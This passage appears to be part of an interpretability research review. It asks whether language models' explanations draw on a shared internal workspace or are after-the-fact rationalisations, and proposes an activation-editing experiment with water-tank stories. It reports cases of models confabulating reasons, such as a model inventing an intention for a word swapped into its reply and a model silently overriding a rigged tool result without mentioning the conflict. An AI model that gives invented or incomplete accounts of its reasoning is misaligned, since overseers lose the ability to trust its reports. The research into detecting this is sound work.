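| The rest | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space held at its original values | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part was only 6% to 7% of the representation in the report experiment and roughly 10% to 15% in the other, but it produced most of the effect in both. The last row suggests that the rest acts mainly through the J-space. This is the best evidence so far that answers and reports can draw on the same internal representation. In the tank example, a model that uses B's level in its silent reasoning would often have that level in a form it can report.

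Numbers are difficult, though. In a test across countries, months, animals and number words, each swap should have changed the answers to several questions. Swapping France for China, for example, should change the capital, the language and the continent. Only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength. Countries did best and number words did worst. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in a way that doesn't line up with the number tokens. But when Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers.

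### States that a model uses but cannot report

The same information can be reportable in one task and not in another. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage with lines of fixed width, it has to track how many characters it has written so that it breaks the line in the right place. In that task, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the model was asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens, and the swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it was asked what letter the number starts with, the swap changed its answer from F to S. The results were similar across 11 passages.

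A model also doesn't always use what is in its J-space. When the model read Spanish passages, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" made the model say the passage was in French and name Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

Likewise, a model might use B's level to work out whether valve 2 opens, but bring the level into the J-space, where it can be reported, only when someone asks why. A researcher who looked only in the J-space would conclude that the model had computed the level only when asked, as the third view predicts, even though the model had tracked it all along.

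### Suppressing the reportable set

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-space directions at every token, over a range of layers. They did not remove any word that the unedited model was about to write, because that would have blocked the answer itself. The edit changed the model's predictions on ordinary text relatively little, but its strongest version reduced accuracy on the questions with an unspoken step from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

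The results on 14 tasks followed a similar pattern. Performance barely fell on multiple-choice questions, judgements of grammar and sentiment, and finding an answer in a passage. On summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets, it fell well below that of the unedited Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps hold what the J-space would otherwise need to hold. If so, a model could write a good explanation of the tanks even when it tracks them poorly without writing anything down.

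### Limits and a partial replication

The lens can only identify concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection", for instance, appears as two separate entries, and some readouts make no sense to a human reader. Gurnee and colleagues also can't predict which tasks will need the J-space or say how a representation gets into it.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B with two collaborators. In a review in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Nanda is persuaded that models store intermediate results in a shared space and that the lens gives useful access to it. However, some of the most relevant results did not hold in Qwen. On questions that require an unstated intermediate step, swapping the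 answer always worked better than swapping the step.

A simpler explanation is also possible. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne. If the direction for Paris is roughly the direction for France plus one for "capital city", swapping the France direction for the China direction would change the answer even if the model never used France as an intermediate step. The difference in layers is evidence against this explanation for Claude, but the question remains open for Qwen. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy. The poetry and arithmetic experiments also failed to replicate, which Nanda thinks could be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model.

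### Who treated whom

The lens lists concepts without showing how they are related. "Valve 1 moves 3 litres from A to B" and "Valve 1 moves 3 litres from B to A" would produce the same entries. A system consists of such relations, so a model that could report only the entries couldn't explain it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the workspace may have structure that their lens misses. Patrick Butlin and colleagues, in the same commentary, suggest that the model may have separate items for a dog that does something and a dog that has something done to it, though the lens would show both as "dog".

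*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the J-space carries roles of this kind, which are a form of binding. The study used Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT, and 2,400 sentences such as "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The lawyer was treated by the doctor". A given person was the one who acts in half of the sentences and the one acted on in the other half, with word order and grammar balanced. The models could report the roles. When asked who treated someone, Qwen3.6-27B named the right person 79% of the time, Gemma-3-12B 88% and Gemma-3-27B-IT 99%.

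The researchers then trained linear probes to read a person's role from the activations at the end of the sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

| Where the probe reads | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything except the J-space part | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random directions, as many as in the J-space part | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
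| J-space part | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The J-space part did slightly worse than random directions, and more flexible probes did not help. The near-perfect scores in the first two rows call for some caution, because the probes had apparently learned something about each pair of people, such as doctor and nurse, rather than a general code for who acts. When the researchers trained the probe on two pairs and tested it on a third, its score on the full stream fell to 28.3%, well below chance. At the word for the person, the full stream showed some sign of a general code (59% to 64%), and the J-space part showed almost none (51% to 52%).

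Timing may also matter, because the question about roles came after the sentence and so could not affect the model's internal state at the sentence's end. In the line-width experiment, the count entered the J-space only when the task required it, and roles might likewise enter it only once the model is asked about them. Probing at the words of the question would be a fairer test.

Dawlah and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-space directions and measured

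deficit = share of the role margin lost − share of the recall margin lost

The role margin is how strongly the model prefers the right person when asked about roles. The recall margin is the same measure for a question that doesn't depend on roles, which asks which person fits a professional cue. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the directions at the word for the person reduced accuracy on roles from 99% to 74%, with a deficit of 0.275, compared with 0.006 for random directions. Two other versions of the lens gave similar results. Qwen showed no damage specific to roles. Gemma-3-12B became worse at both roles and recall, so its damage can't count as specific to roles.

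Gemma-3-27B-IT is the only one of the three models trained to follow instructions, and it is larger than the other Gemma, so it is unclear whether training or size made the difference. Its result is odd given the table, because removing the J-space part harmed a relation that probes could barely read from that part. Perhaps the J-space represents the person, the role is represented elsewhere, and the model needs both to connect them.

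In a third test, the researchers pushed the activations along a direction for roles. In two models this changed whom the model named, but the effect was about the same whether or not the person was the doer in the sentence. A direction taken from someone who wasn't in the sentence gave much the same result on this comparison. They conclude that the workspace contains directions that steer what a model reports about roles, but not the representation it uses to assign them. The steering evidence is weak because a separate check of their editing method, in which they swapped one person for another, failed in all three models.

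Models can still report relations, since all three usually named the right person. They may do it one name at a time. The model would use binding information outside the J-space to look up who did the treating, and only the result, "doctor", would have to be in reportable form. An explanation of the tanks could work the same way, with the model looking up where valve 1 sends its water as it writes the sentence about valve 1. The explanation would still depend on a real representation of the plumbing, but nobody could have read the plumbing from the J-space beforehand.

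### Training models to describe their activations

What a model can report also depends on its training. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first released in November 2025, trained models to describe three things:

- **Features.** What kind of text activates a given direction in the activations? A good description might be "city names".
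- **Patching.** If activations from "Rome is the capital of" replace those in "Paris is the capital of", does the output change, and to what?
- **Hints.** If someone removes "Hint: B" from a multiple-choice question, does the answer change, and to what?

The researchers got the correct descriptions from standard interpretability methods and from running the interventions. For patching and hints, they counted an explanation as correct only if both parts were correct. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B to explain Qwen3-8B and compared its explanations with Qwen3-8B's explanations of itself.

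| Task | Qwen explains Qwen | Llama explains Qwen | Qwen without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Hints | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The advantage is much larger than the few points by which models' ordinary explanations beat other models' explanations at predicting their behaviour. The last column shows that, without training, Qwen predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half of the answers would change. The information was available to the model, but the model put it into words only after training.

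The models described features of Llama-3.1-8B. Another language model scored each description from 0 to 1 for its similarity to a reference description. The researchers also checked how well each description predicted where the feature would be active. On similarity, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.76, compared with 0.70 for Qwen3-8B and 0.59 for copying the description of the most similar feature in the training data. The larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.64, or 0.74 when the researchers aligned its activations with those of Llama-3.1-8B.

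But two close relatives of the target, Llama-3-8B and the version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions, both scored 77. They are different models from the target, so the advantage can't come from a model's access to its own computation in a strict sense. Li and colleagues think the advantage depends on how similar the explainer's activations are to the target's.

The result with hints also has a more ordinary explanation. Qwen could work out its answer again without the hint, which could also explain the similar reports that Guo and colleagues trained. Llama would often reach a different answer, so its predictions would be worse. None of the three tasks required a model to report the state of a described system.

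### Noticing a change without naming it

A model may also be able to report that something in its activations has changed but not what changed. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) told two models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, that a researcher might insert a "thought" into their activations. They added a direction for one of 821 concepts, such as bread or lightning, to the model's activations and asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about.

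With a concept inserted, Qwen claimed to detect something in 53.9% of its coherent replies at its best layer, and Llama did in 31.7% at its best layer. Neither did so in any of the 80 runs without an insertion. But Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time, and Llama at most 12.9%. Of Qwen's wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Other wrong guesses also tended to be common, concrete things unrelated to the inserted concept.

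Some of the detections probably came only from a tendency to say yes. At many layers, the models claimed that another model had received a thought as often as they claimed to have received one themselves. Even at one of the better settings, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported its own inserted thoughts more often than that at these settings, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some of the detection is real.

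Lederman and Mahowald also found that some changes affected naming more than detection. Naming improved more than detection when the model had written the concept's name earlier in the conversation. When they stopped adding the direction once the model began its reply, detection hardly changed, but the model named the right concept much less often if the direction had been added in the later layers. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while right ones took up to 43 words on average. They think that the model detects only that something is unusual, and that the added direction gradually pushes it towards talking about the right concept. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their choices.

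Gurnee and colleagues had more success with Sonnet 4.5. When they inserted a concept's direction from the lens, the model named the concept in most trials. It rarely did so when they inserted the part of the concept's representation outside the J-space, even at several times the strength. Lederman and Mahowald took their directions from differences in activations. In Sonnet, such directions lie mostly outside the J-space, which may explain some of the difference in results, although the models differ too.

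A wrong level in an explanation of the tanks is therefore hard to interpret. If a patch changes B's level and the explanation gives neither the old level nor the new one, the patch may still have affected the explanation. The model may have detected an anomaly and filled in a likely number.

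## An experiment that would separate the three views

A wrong level in an explanation is hard to interpret, so it would be better to score a fact with only two possible values. The experiment proposed here scores whether water moves when the operator first opens valve 2, which the text about the tanks never states. The experiment combines published methods, but nobody appears to have run it.

In the text, which stays the same throughout, B starts with 2 litres and the operator opens valve 2, then valve 1, then valve 2 again. The researchers change only the model's internal value for B's starting level, from 2 litres to 4.

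| | B starts with 2 (text) | B starts with 4 (edit) |
|---|---|---|
| First opening of valve 2 | does nothing | moves 2 litres |
| B after valve 1 | 5 | 5 |
| B at the end | 3 | 3 |
| C at the end | 2 | 4 |

B's level is the same in both histories from valve 1 onwards, so an explanation of the edited history needs to differ only in B's starting level, the first opening and C.

After the question, the researchers write either 2 or 4 litres as the answer in the model's reply, then ask the model to explain it. The shown answer cannot affect the activations at earlier words, because information flows only from earlier words to later ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a model's activations are identical whether it wrote an answer or received it in the prompt. The researchers can therefore combine either internal level with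 either shown answer.

They make the edit in one of two places:

- **At the description.** They edit the word that gives B's level, in early layers, before later words have picked up the original value.
- **Where the answer forms.** They edit the words from the first valve opening up to the one from which the model predicts its answer. The description still gives B's level as 2.

### What each view predicts

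If the answer and the explanation share one representation of the tanks, both edits should change the explanation. The model should then write that the first opening moved water, whichever answer it is shown. If the model assembles the state on demand, it goes back to the description when asked why, so only an edit to the description should change the explanation. If the model only rationalises, neither edit should affect the explanation, which should fit the answer shown. For example, if that answer is that C holds 4 litres, the model should write that valve 2 must have worked both times.

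The table shows what the explanation should have the first opening do.

| Edit to B | Answer shown | Shared state | Rationalisation | Assembly on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| None | 4 | nothing | moves water | nothing |
| At the description | 2 | moves water | nothing | moves water |
| At the description | 4 | moves water | moves water | moves water |
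| Where the answer forms | 2 | moves water | nothing | nothing |
| Where the answer forms | 4 | moves water | moves water | nothing |

The fifth row is the most informative, because only a shared state predicts that the model will write that water moved.

Real models will probably show a mixture. Let m(s, a) be the share of explanations in which the first opening moves water when the internal level is s and the shown answer is a. For each place of editing,

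effect of the state = ½ [m(4,2) − m(2,2) + m(4,4) − m(2,4)]

effect of the shown answer = ½ [m(2,4) − m(2,2) + m(4,4) − m(4,2)]

Suppose m(2,2) is 10%, m(2,4) is 40%, m(4,2) is 20% and m(4,4) is 50%. Then the state has an effect of 10 percentage points and the shown answer has an effect of 30. In this case the model mostly rationalises but also uses the state.

Unlike Eftekharizadeh's test, the crossed design can separate the content of the state from its agreement with the shown answer. If a model responded only to whether the state and answer agree, m(2,2) would equal m(4,4) and m(2,4) would equal m(4,2), so both effects above would be zero.

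One pattern would remain ambiguous, in which the explanation changes with edits at the description and with no others. A model that assembles the state on demand would produce this pattern, but so could a model that justifies the shown answer, re-reads the description as it does so, and follows the description when the two conflict. Checking whether an edit at the description also changes the model's own answer helps a little. If it doesn't, the model didn't get the answer from B's level, and an explanation that cites B's level is a rationalisation. If the edit changes both the answer and the explanation, the experiment can't distinguish the two kinds of model.

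A positive result where the answer forms would also not show when the model built the state. It might have kept a record while reading, or built the state at the question and then reused it. Separate edits at the valve openings and at the question could help distinguish these possibilities. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) made a similar comparison with boxes whose contents swap. Patching the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect than patching the end of the sentence about the swap, which suggests that the model works out what is in each box mainly when it has to answer.

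### The closest published experiments

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to the crossed design. Claude Opus 4.1 read a sentence and was asked for the word that came to mind, but the experimenter put a random word, such as "bread", into its reply. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. In another condition, the experimenter also added the direction for "bread" to the model's activations while it read the sentence. The model then called the word an accident less often, and when it accepted the word as its own, it made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the direction after the forced word had no similar effect. As a control, the experimenter added directions for unrelated words, to check that the effect depended on the matching one.

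An earlier internal state therefore influenced whether the model accepted the answer as its own, but the model still invented the reason it gave. The tanks would allow a stricter test, because B's level determines what the first opening did, while having "bread" in mind doesn't imply any particular reason.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma 3 27B stores its confidence when it answers a trivia question or computes it only when asked for a rating. Adding a direction for high or low confidence at the line break straight after the answer changed the later rating, which should not happen if the model computed its confidence only when giving the rating. This edit worked best in layers 21 to 25, while the same edit at the colon before the rating worked best in layers 30 to 35. This order suggests that the model stores its confidence first and retrieves it later.

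They also blocked attention between chosen words, and concluded that the model does not work out its confidence afresh from the question and the answer. A similar test for the tanks would stop the words of the explanation from attending to the word that gives B's starting level. A shared state should survive this, while a model that assembles the state on demand should lose track of B.

### Preparing the items and the edit

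The experiment needs a few hundred stories with different containers, amounts and thresholds, and an open model that can solve them without writing out the steps, because written levels would become part of the text. Each story has a twin that differs only in B's starting level, for example 4 litres instead of 2. A model that counts valve openings gives 4 for both twins, and one that copies "2 litres" from the valve rule gives 2 for both. Researchers should therefore keep only pairs in which the model gets both answers right.

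The next step is to find the internal value on a separate set of stories. Jin and Rinard, who studied a small model that learned to write programs for moving a robot around a grid, offer a way to check how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They compare a probe trained on the robot's true states with one trained on the states that would follow if the same commands had different meanings. If the alternative states are at least as easy to learn and the probe trained on the true states is still more accurate, the difference must come from the language model. For the tanks, the alternative labels could come from a rule that valve 2 works only when B holds less than 4 litres.

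Researchers can then use the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) to search for the part of the activations that plays the role of B's level, so that they can edit it. The study of the restaurant stories took a similar approach.

Researchers should then fix the words, layers and strength of the edit before looking at any explanations. They should choose the place where editing B's level has the clearest effect on the *answer*, rather than the layer where the level is easiest to decode. This does not bias the result in any obvious way, because the test concerns the explanation. Eftekharizadeh used 202 questions to develop the method, 298 to settle the remaining choices and 1,616 for a single final test, which is a good division to follow.

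The edit must change the model's own answer from 2 to 4 on stories that played no part in these choices. Otherwise, there may be no internal value for the explanation to share. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a case in which a model was told to secretly choose one of ten options, but its later answers were spread across all ten, so the instruction had not created a choice. When the text itself stated a secret choice, the model assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. In the final test, researchers should keep the stories where the edit fails, because the stories where it works may be the ones the model tracks best.

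### Controls and scoring

The main edit should change the answer to 4, but a model can also get 4 by counting valve openings. If the edit merely disrupted the model's computation, the model might still answer 4 by counting, which would appear to confirm the prediction. Other edits can rule this out.

| Text | Internal edit | C at the end | First opening | What the edit tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
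| B holds 2 | B becomes 4 | 4 | moves water | the main prediction |
| B holds 4 | B becomes 2 | 2 | nothing | whether the model falls back on counting |
| B holds 1 | B becomes 3 | 2 | nothing | whether any rise of 2 litres has the same effect |
| B holds 2, C holds 0 | C becomes 2 | 4 | nothing | whether the model works backwards from an internal answer of 4 |

The last row matters most where the answer forms, because an edit there may change the model's internal answer as well as B's level. After the edit to C, an explanation that worked backwards from an internal answer of 4 would wrongly describe water moving through the first opening. Kumaran and colleagues made a similar comparison by swapping activations between answers with the same confidence and between answers with different confidence. Only the swaps between answers with different confidence systematically shifted the rating towards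 that of the other answer.

The experiment also needs the control directions fitted to scrambled levels, with a report of how much each edit changed the activations.

Whoever scores the explanations should not know which edit or shown answer produced them. Explanations usually repeat the final amount, so someone else should remove it first. The scorer then records whether each explanation says the first opening moved water, says it did nothing, or doesn't mention it. Objections to the shown answer need a separate count. If the model objects to "2 litres" more often after an edit made where the answer forms, the edited state has affected its reply, even if the reply never mentions the first opening.

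### How many stories it takes

Suppose that after a control edit, 10% of explanations have the first opening move water, just through mistakes. Suppose also that researchers want to detect a rise to 20% after the real edit. The usual approximation for comparing two proportions is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, called 80% power. This gives

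n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01 = 196

stories per condition. The six conditions in the table of predictions would take 1,176 explanations, plus those for the controls. If 60% of the pairs pass the screening, researchers need to write about 327 pairs. The formula assumes different stories in each condition, and reusing the same ones usually requires fewer.

A weak edit would require many more stories. If the edit works in only half of the stories, the rise is from 10% to 15% instead of from 10% to 20%, and the formula gives 682 stories per condition.

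Counting explanations would also miss very small effects. In one of Eftekharizadeh's tests on Qwen3-1.7B, 1,126 of 1,164 scores for the written explanations were exactly zero, because the edits rarely changed a word. Researchers could therefore add a more sensitive measure by starting the explanation with "The first time the operator opened valve 2, it" and comparing the probabilities of "moved" and "did". This measure should be secondary, because the prompt may lead the model to work out what happened.

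### What an edit can get wrong

An edit can create activations that the model would never produce on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this across many kinds of intervention. Such activations can set off pathways that normally do nothing, so the output may change as predicted, but for the wrong reason. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), researchers disagree about how common this is in practice.

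The tank edit is open to this problem because it puts an internal 4 next to a written 2, which never happens naturally. Taking the value from a real twin story makes the 4 itself realistic but not the combination. Researchers can at least measure how unusual the result is. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) uses the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)]

where a is the edited activation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of natural ones. By default, the library flags values above 2. That threshold would be far too low for a whole residual stream, because D² averages d for normally distributed data with d dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions, ordinary activations would have a D of about 32. It would be safer to base the threshold on natural activations from other stories.

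The search for the internal value can also give a false positive, because a flexible enough mapping will match almost any network to almost any algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that such mappings always exist under its assumptions, and shows that researchers can learn them in practice even for networks that do not solve the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) raises the related problem of mappings that work through spurious pathways. Researchers should therefore use only linear mappings, test the result on new kinds of system, such as grain silos, and repeat the search on a network with random weights. If they find B's level in the random network too, the match comes from the mapping rather than from anything the model learned.

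A negative result would be weak evidence, because the written "2" stays in the model's context and the model may keep other copies of B's level. The result may also depend on how the request for an explanation is worded, so the experiment should use several wordings. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers inserted a concept into a model's stored activations from earlier words and then asked about it. By default, the insertion hardly affected the replies. When the prompt included a document about how a model might access such activations, the model identified the insertion 39.9% of the time, with 0.8% false alarms. Lederman and Mahowald also found that their results were very sensitive to the prompt.

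### A weaker version for closed models

Researchers outside the company that runs a closed model can't edit its activations, but they can tell the model it gave a different answer, as Wu did in an experiment with false choices. The model first gives only a number, because some of Wu's models detected the false choice from the reasons they had given earlier. If it answers 2 litres, the researchers calmly thank it for answering 4 and ask it to explain. The control uses the same words with the correct number.

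The wording should also not pressure the model. Wu included a condition that correctly stated the model's choice but pushed the model to change it. The median model gave in 91.4% of the time, and models that had reliably corrected the calm false statement also gave in.

A second control would label the answer of 4 litres as another model's. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that a model tended to stick to an answer labelled as its own. When the answer was labelled as another model's, the model changed the answer 33.2% of the time with the answer in view and 31.3% with it hidden, which is not a significant difference. If a model justifies 4 litres only when the answer is labelled as its own, it isn't just explaining whatever number it sees.

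Models can also invent a history for text they didn't write. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), researchers secretly replaced a word in a model's reply with "rowboat". The model apologised and claimed it had meant to write "That's all!"

This version can detect rationalisation, but it can't distinguish a shared state from assembly on demand, because the two views predict the same results unless someone edits the activations. Changing B's level in the transcript after the answer wouldn't help. The model's activations depend only on the text it receives, so the new transcript would replace the old state.

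### Reading the activations as text

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that could help with both finding and editing B's level. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two adapted copies of the language model under study. The *verbaliser* turns an activation h into a short text, and the *reconstructor* tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the average error

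L = average of ‖h − reconstructor(verbaliser(h))‖²

The researchers score the reconstruction by the share of the variation in the activations that it recovers. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

For the tanks, the verbaliser could show whether an edited activation now reads as "valve 2 works". It could also provide the edit. Researchers would change "2 litres" to "4 litres" in the verbaliser's text, run both versions through the reconstructor and take the difference Δ. They would then steer with

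h_new = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method on Claude Opus 4.6, which was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". After they changed rabbits to mice in the text, the model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead, but the steering succeeded only about half the time.

*VERS* (2026) used the same method to make a model doubt its reasoning. The share of next paragraphs that began with doubt rose from 8.8% to 35.1%, while a random vector of the same length had no such effect. The study used a weak edit because stronger control edits also changed how often the model expressed doubt.

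One of the case studies by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues resembles part of the crossed design. Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The verbaliser's texts suggested that the model had already worked out 491 and returned to that result. A map of its features supported this: the model drew on both numbers, but more strongly on its own. A result the model computes internally can therefore override one it is shown, at least in its answer.

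The verbaliser's texts are less reliable on details than on general themes, and whether B holds 2 or 4 litres is a detail. A good reconstruction also doesn't prove that the text is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. If the verbaliser always wrote "B holds 4 litres" for activations that encode only that valve 2 worked, the reconstructor could learn to match that sentence to those activations and still score well. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore evaluates each claim in the text separately. For the tanks, that means scoring the text's claim about the first opening on its own.

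Another objection is that the verbaliser might just recover the surrounding words from the activation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested models trained to hint at a secret word without ever using it. The verbaliser named the word at 14% to 27% of positions, so it can do more than copy, though the hints may have helped it guess. The tank text also leaves out what the first opening did, but the verbaliser is itself a language model and could work this out from the description if the activation preserved enough of the wording. Editing B's level would help test this, because the recovered wording would still give 2 litres and imply that nothing moved.

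Each autoencoder reads only one layer. The baseline version in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), for example, reads layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. B's level might be easiest to edit at a different layer, so researchers may have to train their own autoencoder. For Gemma-3-27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.
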